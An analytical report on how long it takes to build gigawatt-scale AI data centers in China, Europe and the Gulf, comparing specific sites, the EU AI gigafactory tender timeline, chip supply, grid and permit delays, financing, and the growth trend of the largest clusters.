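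Companies may be building in stages because of the chip shortage. A company that expects few chips this year and better ones next year saves money by delaying its halls. Building 6 at Horinger is due to use a generation of chips that Huawei had only begun to produce when the shell went up, and DeepSeek's schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

**Spreading capacity over many sites** is also common. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Ulanqab alone had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, with more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) in total investment. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 23 MW per project. National policy has encouraged this since 2022, but many of the inland sites sat idle, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*.

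But China does not seem to spread its capacity more thinly than other countries. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 GW in over 1,000 Chinese facilities, an average of about 24 MW. Their figures for the rest of the world imply an average of about 17 MW. Local governments and companies also sometimes concentrate scarce chips. In a 2025 plan for 39 data centers, described by Tom's Hardware, one site was to get 80,500 of the 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips.

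Huawei has also put a larger share of its chips in one place than Nvidia's customers have. Horinger has 11% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026, while Colossus 2's computing capacity equals about 6% of a single year of Nvidia's output. The American site is still larger because Nvidia's supply is so much larger, so chip scarcity is the best explanation for the gap and part of the reason for the staging.

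Chinese companies have also been able to use foreign clouds instead of building at home. A South China Morning Post report, cited by ServerNews in October, forecast that they would have remote access to about one million H100e abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. The forecast came before Washington's November rule on data centers that serve Chinese firms. That rule could sharply reduce this access and make large domestic sites more urgent.

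### What foreign chips would change

If Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's best chips, they could multiply the computing capacity of their existing sites without adding power. The table assumes each GB300 uses 2 kW and provides 2.5 H100e, or 1,250 H100e per megawatt. For Z.ai, it assumes the reported gigawatt is facility power, of which about 770 MW would reach the servers and network.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e with Chinese chips or H20s | H100e with GB300s |
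|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 211,000 |
| VNET, running now | 221 | 123,000 | 276,000 |
| Horinger, four buildings at full cooling capacity | 286 | 104,000 at 76% occupancy | 358,000 |
| VNET, nine buildings | 700 | 388,000 | 875,000 |
| Z.ai, full design | 770 | About 370,000 | 963,000 |

Only Z.ai's site would come close to today's threshold of one million H100e, and only if its full power supply is ready. It would need 385,000 GB300s. If it received 10% of Nvidia's 2026 output, the last chips would arrive about 13 months after the order. If it received 5%, they would arrive after about 21 months. Training could begin earlier on part of the cluster.

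The halls would also need changes, because a rack of 72 GB300s would need about 144 kW, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses about 35 kW per rack. Owners could keep much of the outdoor cooling plant, but they would have to bring far more power and cooling liquid to each rack. They could do this work while waiting for the chips.

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that three million H200s could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centers. The chips would need about 4.2 GW at the first Colossus's power per chip, more than twice the combined IT power of Zhangbei, Horinger, Z.ai's site and the nine-building VNET campus. To house them, Chinese builders would have to move other tenants out of existing halls or build new halls.

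If the record keeps growing at its recent pace, the largest cluster will have 5.3 million H100e in January 2028. Z.ai's site would have less than a fifth of that, even when full of GB300s. Matching that cluster with GB300s would take more than 4 GW of IT power at one site, and VNET's campus in Ulanqab took 20 months to get its first 221 MW running.

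## European projects: Norway, France, Britain and the planned EU gigafactories

AI data centers take about as long to build in Europe as in China or the Gulf, but European projects often wait longer for a customer, a permit or a grid connection. The European Union has spent 22 months on legislation and tendering for seven large sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. The first site could plausibly open in autumn 2028, with a small fraction of frontier-scale capacity.

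### Five projects compared

The European project with the best-documented dates is at Øvrebø in southern Norway, where the Norwegian developer Bulk Infrastructure built a data center for the American cloud company CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*, work was under way by 23 January 2024 and the servers were running by 27 July 2025, 551 days later. Bulk met its promised date of summer 2025. Crews may have started before January, so the build could have taken somewhat longer than 551 days.

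The building has 42 MW of IT power, the same as the first building at Huawei's Horinger campus, which took 612 days. It holds about 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which provide 51,000 H100e, compared with 19,000 H100e at Horinger. Europe is therefore no slower than China at this size, and it gets far more computing power per megawatt because it can buy Nvidia's chips.

Øvrebø has not grown since. An August 2026 image described in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* shows a large area of cleared land beside the building. Bulk says the land could hold more AI data centers, but has not named a customer.

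| Site and developer | Announced | Permit or works | First operation | Running now | Planned | What mainly set the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Øvrebø, Norway (Bulk, for CoreWeave) | By January 2024 | Works by January 2024 | July 2025 | 42 MW | Expansion, no size given | Construction |
| Narvik, Norway (Nscale) | July 2025 | Works on 100 MW by September 2026 | 2027, planned | None | 230 MW, later 520 MW | Customers, then construction |
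| Sines, Portugal (Start Campus) | April 2021 | Works from 2022 | By 2025 | 26 MW in the first building | 1.2 GW by 2030 | Probably permits |
| Fouju, France (MGX, Mistral and partners) | May 2025 | Works planned from late 2026 | 2028, planned | None | 1.4 GW | Permits and preparation |
| Loughton, Britain (Nscale) | January 2025 | No confirmed date | Promised for 2026, since delayed | None | 50 MW, later 90 MW | Construction, then loss of the customer |

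### Projects that lost or changed customers

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway with Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian investment firm. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* set a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips at the site, near Narvik in the Arctic, by the end of 2026. Nscale will miss that target by a wide margin because the first building is not due until 2027. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the contractor, Hent, now has orders for three buildings totaling 100 MW, less than half of the initial 230 MW planned for the site.

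OpenAI never signed a contract for the capacity. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported in April that Microsoft would rent 30,000 more chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. OpenAI still plans to use the site through Microsoft, at a lower cost, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

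Demand for Narvik therefore survived, but the change of customer probably delayed the project. Hent announced its contracts for the last 75 MW in September, about five months after Microsoft's deal. This suggests that Nscale waited for a firm customer before ordering the buildings, as companies that have to borrow for construction normally do.

At Loughton, north-east of London, the delays came first and led to the loss of the main customer. In January 2025 the British government announced that Nscale would build an AI data center there by 2026, and Microsoft later became its main customer. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 after several delays, according to Røise (2026), in *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale*. Nscale now has to find another tenant, and lenders may want to see one before they pay for the rest of the project. In November 2026 Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper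 enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, reported that Microsoft had also turned down an option to more than double another Nscale contract.

A company can have contracts for many more chips than it has running. Nscale's own figures show that only about 25,000, or 5%, of the 461,000 chips covered by its customer agreements were active at the end of August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026).

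OpenAI announced Stargate UK, also with Nscale, in September 2025 and put it on hold about seven months later. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Secures Former OpenAI "Stargate" Site in Norway for AI Infrastructure* gives OpenAI's reasons as high energy costs and uncertainty about regulation. Energy costs are a plausible reason because British electricity is expensive. But OpenAI gave up its direct role in Narvik at about the same time, after praising the cheap hydropower there, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

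A company building for its own models would avoid this problem because it would be its own customer, but it would still have to convince lenders that it could pay.

### Planning consent and local restrictions

Construction cannot legally start without a permit, however much money and equipment the builder has. In July 2026, the French start-up Sesterce announced the building permit for an AI data center at Alixan, in south-east France (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*). If work started immediately and took as long as at Øvrebø, the site would open in early 2028.

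France's largest plan is at Fouju, south-east of Paris. MGX of Abu Dhabi, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the AI company Mistral and Nvidia announced a 1.4 GW campus there in May 2025. They expected to start building in the second half of 2026, after more than a year of approvals and preparation, and to open the first part in 2028, about three years after the announcement. Nebius plans 240 MW of capacity near Lille, according to Euronews.

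Planning approval can come faster when the land already has an industrial use. Blackstone, an American investment company, bought the site of a failed battery factory at Cambois in north-east England in 2024. By March 2025 the local council had given outline approval for up to ten data center buildings. Each building would still need detailed approval, but the main decision took less than a year, which is short compared with the wait for a grid connection.

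The Portuguese case shows that a permit can become a risk even after the authorities grant it. In April 2021 Start Campus announced its data center at Sines, next to a coal power station that had closed three months earlier. In November 2023 a criminal investigation that covered the project's permits helped bring down the Portuguese government. Construction continued, and the first building was ready by 2025, about four years after the announcement. It is uncertain how much of that time the permits account for, but a building of its size, 26 MW, should take less than two years.

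Local rules can also delay a site after construction has started. Nscale's project at Glomfjord, in northern Norway, was six months late in October 2026. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) lists restrictions by local authorities among the causes, along with slow building work, a transformer fire and leaks in the cooling system. Leaks and fires are the sort of fault that commissioning reveals. No public account breaks down the delay by cause.

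A US licensing requirement could also delay Glomfjord. Nscale is building it for ByteDance, so Nscale or its suppliers will almost certainly need a licence for the chips under November's US rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies.

The grid is the more serious obstacle to a gigawatt-scale site, even in Norway. Nscale wants to build up to 1 GW at Hemnes, south of Glomfjord, but the grid connection queue is full, so another project would have to leave it first (Valle, 2026, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*).

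### How the gigafactory programme reached its first deadline

The European Commission proposed the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five sites (Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*). By June, it had received 76 expressions of interest from companies and governments. It could not yet choose among them because the EU had no legal basis for supporting such sites.

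In early 2026, Regulation 2026/150 extended the mandate of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries. EuroHPC JU opened the gigafactory tender on 30 July, by which time the plan had grown to seven sites and about €30 billion.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes gigafactories | February 2025 | 0 |
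| EU adopts the legal basis | Early 2026 | About 11 |
| Tender opens | 30 July 2026 | 17 |
| Original deadline for bids | 12 November 2026 | 21 |
| Deadline for large sites | 3 December 2026 | 22 |
| Deadline for medium sites | 4 February 2027 | 24 |
| First contracts, estimate | April 2027 | 26 |
| First opening if set-up takes the full 18 months | October 2028 | 44 |

EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids twice. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the first extension came after EuroHPC JU had received no bids. The lack of bids is limited evidence of poor demand, because the deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for large public contracts often submit in the last days.

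The second extension was more clearly due to national budgets. Governments have to at least match the EU's money, and some had not finished their budget procedures, so EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for medium-sized projects to February. A bidder with land, power and investors can still lose months while a parliament approves its country's share. Under the same notice, all bidders, including those for large sites, had to resubmit their tenders through new links.

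At least one group has used the extra time. Nokia, Nscale, the telecoms company Telia and two smaller firms announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid on 16 November, four days after the original deadline (Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026)). Elsewhere, the delays have added to older complaints. In Portugal, which wants a gigafactory at Sines, the head of the Portuguese-German chamber of commerce said bureaucracy was German investors' main concern (The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026)).

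#### The earliest credible opening

The Commission wants the sites operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). EuroHPC JU expected to choose the winners in early 2027, two to four months after the November deadline. If selection takes as long for the large sites, their winners would be chosen between February and April. Winners have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating.

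A contract signed in April 2027 would allow an opening as late as October 2028. By the same reasoning, medium sites could open as late as the end of 2028. A winner could open in mid-2028 only if it needed about 14 months, which would be realistic with an existing building and power supply. Øvrebø took at least 18 months from the start of work, so the limit is reasonable for a first phase on a prepared site.

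Bidders may start work earlier at their own expense, but a builder that waits for a contract cannot break ground until about 26 months after the original proposal. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in the same month as that proposal, and by the EU's deadline for large sites, Colossus 2 was the world's largest AI data center.

Reaching full size will take longer. EuroHPC JU (2026) gives each consortium up to 12 months to expand, but that period starts only when money from the next EU budget becomes available. The budget begins in 2028, and governments have not yet agreed on it. If the money arrives as the first phase opens, the large sites would reach full size around October 2029.

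### What the gigafactories would add

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum at opening (H100e) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum at full size (H100e) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum IT power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU purchases per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU purchases per site, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

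CoreWeave's single building in Norway already has more computing capacity than a large gigafactory must have when it opens. At full size, a large gigafactory must have at least 100,000 H100e, which is 10% of today's threshold for a frontier-scale cluster. The first Colossus reached that capacity in September 2024. All seven gigafactory sites together would have at least 600,000 H100e, and that minimum is less than half the capacity of Colossus 2.

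Consortia may build more than the minimum. With GB300s, 150 MW of IT power would support about 187,500 H100e. But public funding is capped, so investors would have to pay for anything larger. A consortium may also split a large gigafactory across several locations, as long as one has at least 75,000 H100e.

The modest size makes power easier to find. At a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.3, 150 MW of IT power requires about 195 MW in total, which would fit within the 240 MW temporary supply that France may allow from existing 400 kV lines. Chips should not be a serious obstacle either, since most European buyers need no US licence. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

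Finance is harder because the consortium has to raise the construction money first. The EU will not pay for construction, but it promises to buy computing time for five years once a site is running. Its purchases cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so a large site must spend at least €1.18 billion on equipment (€200 million ÷ 0.17) to receive the full €200 million in the first phase. Governments will at least match the EU's purchases.

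EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion, or about €30 billion for seven sites. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU money committed so far at €1 billion, with another €4 billion dependent on the next budget. Most of the income has to come from other customers. The tender allows these to be large American cloud companies, and Open Future argues that they probably will be, which would conflict with the aim of reducing Europe's dependence on them. Loughton shows the risk of a site relying on one such customer.

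The programme also divides its money among seven gigafactories. A frontier-scale cluster of 400,000 GB300s needs 0.8 GW and would cost about $30 billion at Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. The planned investment in all seven gigafactories would pay for roughly one such cluster. Concentrating that investment in one country would be politically difficult because the governments of Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are backing bids for the three large sites alone.

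### Whether Europe can reach frontier scale by 2030

Europe as a whole is adding a good deal of data center capacity, although these cases could support the view that it cannot build at frontier scale this decade. Its data centers had 14,784 MW of power available in 2025, up from 10,539 MW in 2023, according to an industry figure cited by Euronews. That increase of about 2.1 GW a year is spread over many sites. No site in the table has yet passed 50 MW, and the gigafactories will not reach frontier scale this decade.

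Money is available too. *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and TikTok are investing more than $30.2 billion in Finland. That is about the price of a frontier-scale cluster, but the three companies, none of them European, are spending it on separate projects.

Sines is the best counter-example, because it has a working first building and a plan for 1.2 GW by 2030. Filled with GB300s, the campus would provide 1.5 million H100e if the 1.2 GW is IT power, or about 1.15 million if it is facility power, and both figures pass today's threshold. To meet that plan, Start Campus would have to add just under 300 MW a year, or 0.8 MW a day, which is less than half the average pace at Colossus 2. Construction alone should not prevent that. It would be harder to secure the full power supply and find customers willing to pay for more than a gigawatt.

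A European site could therefore have a million H100e by the end of 2030, but only if Sines or Fouju stays close to schedule. It is much less likely to match the largest cluster of that time. Even if the size of the largest cluster doubled only every 14 months, half the recent rate, it would reach about 17 million H100e by December 2030. Newer chips could multiply Sines's computing capacity, but matching that cluster would take more than ten times what the site would have with GB300s.

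Sines is also weak evidence of how long a European company would need to build its own cluster, since Microsoft is the main customer announced there so far. Fouju is a better example because one of its partners, Mistral, trains its own models. But the first part of the project is not due until 2028, and the partners have not said how much of the 1.4 GW Mistral would use.

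## How long the whole would take: schedules for four kinds of builder

A Gulf state that decided in December 2026 to build a gigawatt cluster could probably start training on it around the middle of 2030. A European group would need until 2031, even on a site that already has a grid connection. A Chinese firm could finish a gigawatt site in late 2029, but with domestic chips the site would have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's current computing capacity. All these dates have wide ranges, and by then the largest cluster will probably be much larger than Colossus 2.

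### Build times side by side

Times in the table start from the first visible work at each site. All power figures are estimates, and "forecast" marks capacity that nobody has yet seen running.

| Site | Started with | Months to first operation | IT power then (MW) | MW per month to then | Later capacity | MW per month to then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Empty factory | 3.6 | 35 | 10 | 340 MW after 15 months | 23 |
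| Colossus 2 | Warehouse | 7.7 | 239 | 31 | 946 MW after 15.5 months | 61 |
| Stargate UAE | Empty land | 17.7 (forecast) | 200 (forecast) | 11 | 1,000 MW after 31 months (forecast) | 32 |
| Horinger | Empty land | 20.1 | 42 | 2 | 170 MW after 34 months | 5 |
| Øvrebø, Norway | Empty land | 18.1 | 42 | 2 | No growth since | – |

Megawatts per month mostly reflect how many buildings a company puts up at once. Øvrebø took about as long to start operating as Stargate UAE is expected to, but has a fifth of the capacity, because Bulk built one 42 MW building and Khazna is building two of 100 MW. Five buildings like Bulk's, built together in the same 18 months, would have added almost 12 MW a month, slightly more than Khazna's two. But building at that scale also requires five times the electricians and equipment, and a grid connection that few places can offer.

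The average also depends on the date chosen. At Colossus, it rose from 10 to 32 MW a month when the other three halls started, three weeks after the first. Epoch AI warns that real cooling capacity can be twice or half the modelled figure, depending on fan speed.

### Four schedules from December 2026

Each schedule applies the lead-time formula: the slowest of chips, power and buildings, plus commissioning. First operation here means the first 100 to 200 MW, and its building times already include testing. For the full gigawatt of IT power, the schedules add three months to test the whole cluster together. These are the middle estimates for the gigawatt, in months from the decision:

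| Builder | Chips | Grid | On-site generation | Building, with permits | Commissioning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf state with US licences | 25 | 30 | 42 | 39 | 3 | 42 |
| Chinese firm with domestic chips | 31 | 24 | Not needed | 28 | 3 | 34 |
| European group, grid-ready site | 25 | 24 | Not needed | 49 | 3 | 52 |
| European group, no grid-ready site | 25 | 96 | 54 | 49 | 3 | 57 |

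Low and high cases change the slowest parts:

| Builder | First operation: low / middle / high | 1 GW: low / middle / high | Middle date for 1 GW | Critical path | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf state | 21 / 26 / 34 | 33 / 42 / 50 | June 2030 | Buildings | All halls start within months of each other on one campus |
| Chinese firm | 16 / 24 / 38 | 27 / 34 / 71 | October 2029 | Chips | Its share of Huawei's output |
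| European group, grid-ready | 27 / 36 / 48 | 39 / 52 / 66 | April 2031 | Permits, then buildings | Planning permission within 18 months |
| European group, not grid-ready | 27 / 42 / 120 | 39 / 57 / 123 | September 2031 | Gas plant | Permission to run on gas |

**The Gulf schedule** is based on Stargate UAE. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt there to be running 39 months after work apparently began in October 2024. The low case cuts preparation to three months and uses Epoch AI's optimistic construction forecast. The high case adds eight months, assuming the fit-out is as slow as Ajman's.

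Chips should arrive before the halls are ready. With 5% of Nvidia's 2026 output, the last of 500,000 GB300s would arrive after 25 months, and with 3%, after 39 months. The 30 months for the grid are an assumption that depends on the state having power stations with spare capacity. If it had to order new large turbines, they would arrive in 2030 or 2031 and could delay the whole project, though small turbines would probably be in place after 42 months. A Saudi company would also have to wait for licences.

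**The Chinese firm** needs about 550,000 Ascend 950DTs to fill a gigawatt, and these would provide only about 270,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). This schedule assumes that Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory, and that its output grows steadily from 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under a million in 2028, then doubles in 2029. A firm that received 11% of that output, which was Horinger's share of all 910Cs sold, would have enough chips after 31 months. With 20%, it would have enough after 24 months.

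The Chinese figures for chips and buildings are close together, and a delay in either would delay the cluster, so the estimate is probably a little too early. In the high case, the firm builds in stages because it is unsure of its chips, and reaches a gigawatt at the average pace VNET expects for its Ulanqab campus.

Such a site would still be far from frontier scale. Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, the second due in late 2028. Even if Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, a firm with 11% of Huawei's output would not have one million H100e until spring 2030.

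**The European group with a grid-ready site** might buy a closed smelter or power station whose lines and transformers still work. The middle case is 18 months for permits and preparation, about what the partners at Fouju expected, followed by 31 months of construction. The construction figure comes from the Stargate UAE forecast because no European site has reached a gigawatt. If the old transformers were unusable, new ones could take up to five years, and the completion date would then depend on them.

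In the low case, a newcomer would finish in March 2030, which looks ambitious compared with the plan for 1.2 GW at Sines by 2030. But Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that Sines would grow from 32,000 H100e in April 2026 to 470,000 by the end of September 2027. If it does, European construction can be much faster than the record so far suggests.

**Without a grid-ready site**, a European group would have to run on its own gas plant for years. The middle case allows 12 months to secure gas and a permit, 27 to get the first small turbines, three to install them, and another 12 for the rest. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives three to five years for on-site power in the United States, and the total of 54 months falls within that range. If the authorities refuse the gas permit, the group has to wait for a grid connection, and its high case is ten years.

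These ranges don't account for projects that are never completed. According to Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), builders have installed just under 5% of the Grace-Blackwell chips (Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s) in the projects it tracks. About 80% are in projects that companies have only announced, and some of those will never open.

### The record will move in the meantime

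If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, a project that took *t* months would have to match:

target = 1.475 million H100e × 2^(t ÷ 7)

For a 24-month project, the multiplier is 2^(24 ÷ 7), or about 10.8, and the target is 16 million H100e. That is more than nine times Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million for all of OpenAI's data centers combined. With chips like those expected at Stargate UAE, a cluster that size would need 7.9 GW of IT power and cost about $300 billion. Every seven months of delay doubles the target, which raises the cost further.

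The trend is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates within likely margins of error, most simulations gave annual growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times. Over 24 months, that range gives a target of 8 million to 38 million H100e.

#### The expected pause

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record for largest site would return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028. The table compares the largest sites under construction with Epoch AI's trend line on the dates they are due.

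| Due | Site | Projected H100e | Trend on that date | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2, expanded | 1.8 million | 1.9 million | 94% |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | 3.9 million | 51% |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids (possibly for Meta) | 2.25 million | 4.6 million | 49% |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 5.3 million | 70% |

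The pause has not started yet, because Colossus 2 has grown by a third since June and its 1.475 million H100e are almost exactly on the trend line for the end of November. The record is likely to fall behind the trend during 2027. The return to trend also looks weaker than it did in June, because at the end of October Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million H100e to 2.25 million. Only Hyperion is still anywhere near the line, and large projects are often delayed.

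No site now under construction would have 16 million H100e by December 2028. The largest by power that Epoch AI lists is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2.3 GW in the second quarter of that year. According to Epoch AI, the power record has doubled every ten months, and at that rate it would reach 6.6 GW by December 2028. A company could build a new site by then, since Colossus 2 took less than 16 months to reach 946 MW. But that build time is a poor guide to a site seven times as large, so the largest site in late 2028 will probably have well below 16 million H100e, though more than Hyperion's 3.7 million.

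#### Slower growth, or none

The next table gives the target under slower growth. Pilz and colleagues measured the nine-month rate for the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The last column is based on the Gulf builder's middle lead time of 42 months and on the assumption that its gigawatt provides 2.0 million H100e, as Epoch AI expects of Stargate UAE.

| Record doubles every | Target after 24 months | Target after 42 months | Gulf builder's share |
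|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 million | 94 million | 2% |
| 9 months | 9.4 million | 37 million | 5% |
| 14 months | 4.8 million | 12 million | 17% |
| Never | 1.475 million | 1.475 million | 137% |

A single site of 94 million H100e would need nearly all the chips Nvidia may make in 2028, so the seven-month trend almost certainly ends before 2030. Even if growth slows to half that rate, a newcomer that builds one gigawatt would have only about a sixth of the largest cluster's capacity. To match it, the newcomer would have to plan for about 6 GW from the start, and finding that much power would take longer.

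If the record stopped growing now, the Gulf builder would need 730 MW of those newer chips, or 1.2 GW of GB300s, to match it. The two European groups would catch up in 2031 on their middle schedules. A Chinese firm using 950DTs would need more than 5 GW. If growth stopped after Hyperion, a builder with access to Nvidia's chips would need about 1.8 GW to match it, which would cost around $70 billion.

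### Whether long lead times slow the record itself

In an essay written when the first Colossus was still the largest AI supercomputer, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing will soon slow because bigger projects take longer. It estimated that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about six months, and building a very large data center with its own power plant takes two to three years. At $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

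Nobody knows how much money a far larger cluster would earn, so investors are likely to pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next. If each step takes longer, each decision comes later. OpenAI's stock of computing was growing 2.2 times a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Taking lengthening lead times into account, Epoch AI estimated that it would come around 2035.

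The two Memphis sites support the claim that build time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in computing power. Colossus reached 100,000 H100 equivalents in 131 days and Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million in 472, so 11 times the computing power took about 11 months longer.

The longer build did not slow growth in the record cluster size, because xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 eleven days after the first site reached 200,000 chips, long before anyone could know what either site would earn. A company that starts its next site while the last one is still under construction can keep growing at the same rate even if each site takes three years, provided it commits its money earlier.

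Lenders have been willing to do that as well. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly all of that sum, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The essay expected Hyperion, one of its own examples, in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's June projection was January 2028.

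The argument may still hold at the next scale. A 16-million-H100e site would cost about as much as the essay's threshold for new chip factories, and memory plants already limit supply. The pause expected in 2027 is at least consistent with the argument. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be much weaker, at four months per tenfold increase. It also says the argument applies more to a company's whole stock of chips than to its largest training run, since a company can give one run a bigger share of its chips.

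A slowdown would help a newcomer outside the US only if it affected the leaders more. The newcomer has to wait for the same turbines and transformers, and usually has less money to risk on building ahead of demand.

### Paying for a gigawatt

Epoch AI's standard cost is about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Other estimates range from $30 billion, in the Reuters report in The Straits Times, to $50 billion, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang has given as a possible cost, according to The Information. Location seems to have little effect on cost. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* modelled a 100 MW site in the UAE and one in the United States and found similar total costs. An on-site power plant would add 20–40% to the price of the chips, according to Bye, or $4–8 billion for a gigawatt of GB300s.

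The Anthropic loans show how a company can build without having the cash. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the borrower doesn't pay interest on undelivered equipment. Five other projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to build the buildings, with Google's support.

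Most of the debt with Broadcom's guarantee costs 5.75% a year, and the debt without it costs 8.5%. On $38 billion, the difference is about $1 billion a year. Epoch AI points out that the lenders charging the lower rate are also repaid first, so the guarantee explains only part of the gap. A European group would need a similar guarantee from a supplier or a government, while a Gulf state could provide its own.

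Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth at the frontier. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and cites a projection that the industry will need nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Both can be true, because a one-gigawatt cluster would need only a small part of that total. Money matters most at the start for a newcomer, which has to pay for turbine slots, transformers and chips before it has a customer or a permit. A builder that waits for its full loan before ordering adds that wait to its total lead time.

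### What a government could speed up

A government in a hurry could issue permits within weeks, move the project to the front of the grid queue, hand over public land and let crews work day and night. The table is based on the assumptions that governments cut preparation and permits to three months for the Gulf and European builders, and that China's government gives one firm half of Huawei's output.

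| Builder | Usual middle estimate for 1 GW | With emergency powers | What then sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf state | 42 months | 37 | Buildings |
| Chinese firm | 34 | 31 | Buildings |
| European group, grid-ready | 52 | 37 | Buildings |
| European group, not grid-ready | 57 | 45 | Turbine deliveries |

Europe would gain the most, because much of its lead time is administrative. A grid-ready site there could then be finished as fast as one in the Gulf. But emergency laws would have to survive in court, and the new rules would have to cover power lines as well as the data center. Bye describes an American power line that landowners have held up for more than a decade. There are about 1,700 landowners along its route.

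In China, chip allocation would affect computing capacity more than the date for reaching a gigawatt, which would hardly change. With half of Huawei's output, one firm could have a million H100e by about the spring of 2029, a year earlier than with 11% even on the optimistic forecast. The firm would need far more than a gigawatt of power to run them, and all other Chinese companies would have to share the other half of Huawei's output.

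A builder can pay for existing halls, extra shifts and another customer's place in a turbine queue. If the European group without a grid connection got its first turbines after 18 months instead of 27, its emergency schedule would fall from 45 months to 37. A government could also requisition turbines or transformers meant for other projects in its own country, if any were the right size, but whoever had ordered them would have to go without.

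Governments such as those of France and Saudi Arabia cannot, by decree, make a foreign factory cast turbine blades faster or make the US government grant a licence. There are also limits to how fast a plant can be built once the permits are in place. The 3.6 GW West County Energy Center in Florida, one of the largest American gas plants, took five years to build after it received its permit, and Bye treats that as fast.

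### Renting instead of building

Renting can take weeks. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of the first Colossus, and Epoch AI assumes that it had started by 1 June because the announcement promised access within the month. But few sites of that size are available. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that even Anthropic was short of servers in April. A foreign tenant would also depend on the owner and the owner's government. Combining existing sites at home avoids that dependence but adds little computing power. Mistral's new cluster in France has 13,800 chips, or about 35,000 H100e if they are GB300s, so reaching one million H100e would take nearly 30 such clusters. According to Epoch AI, companies have so far run training across several campuses only below frontier scale.
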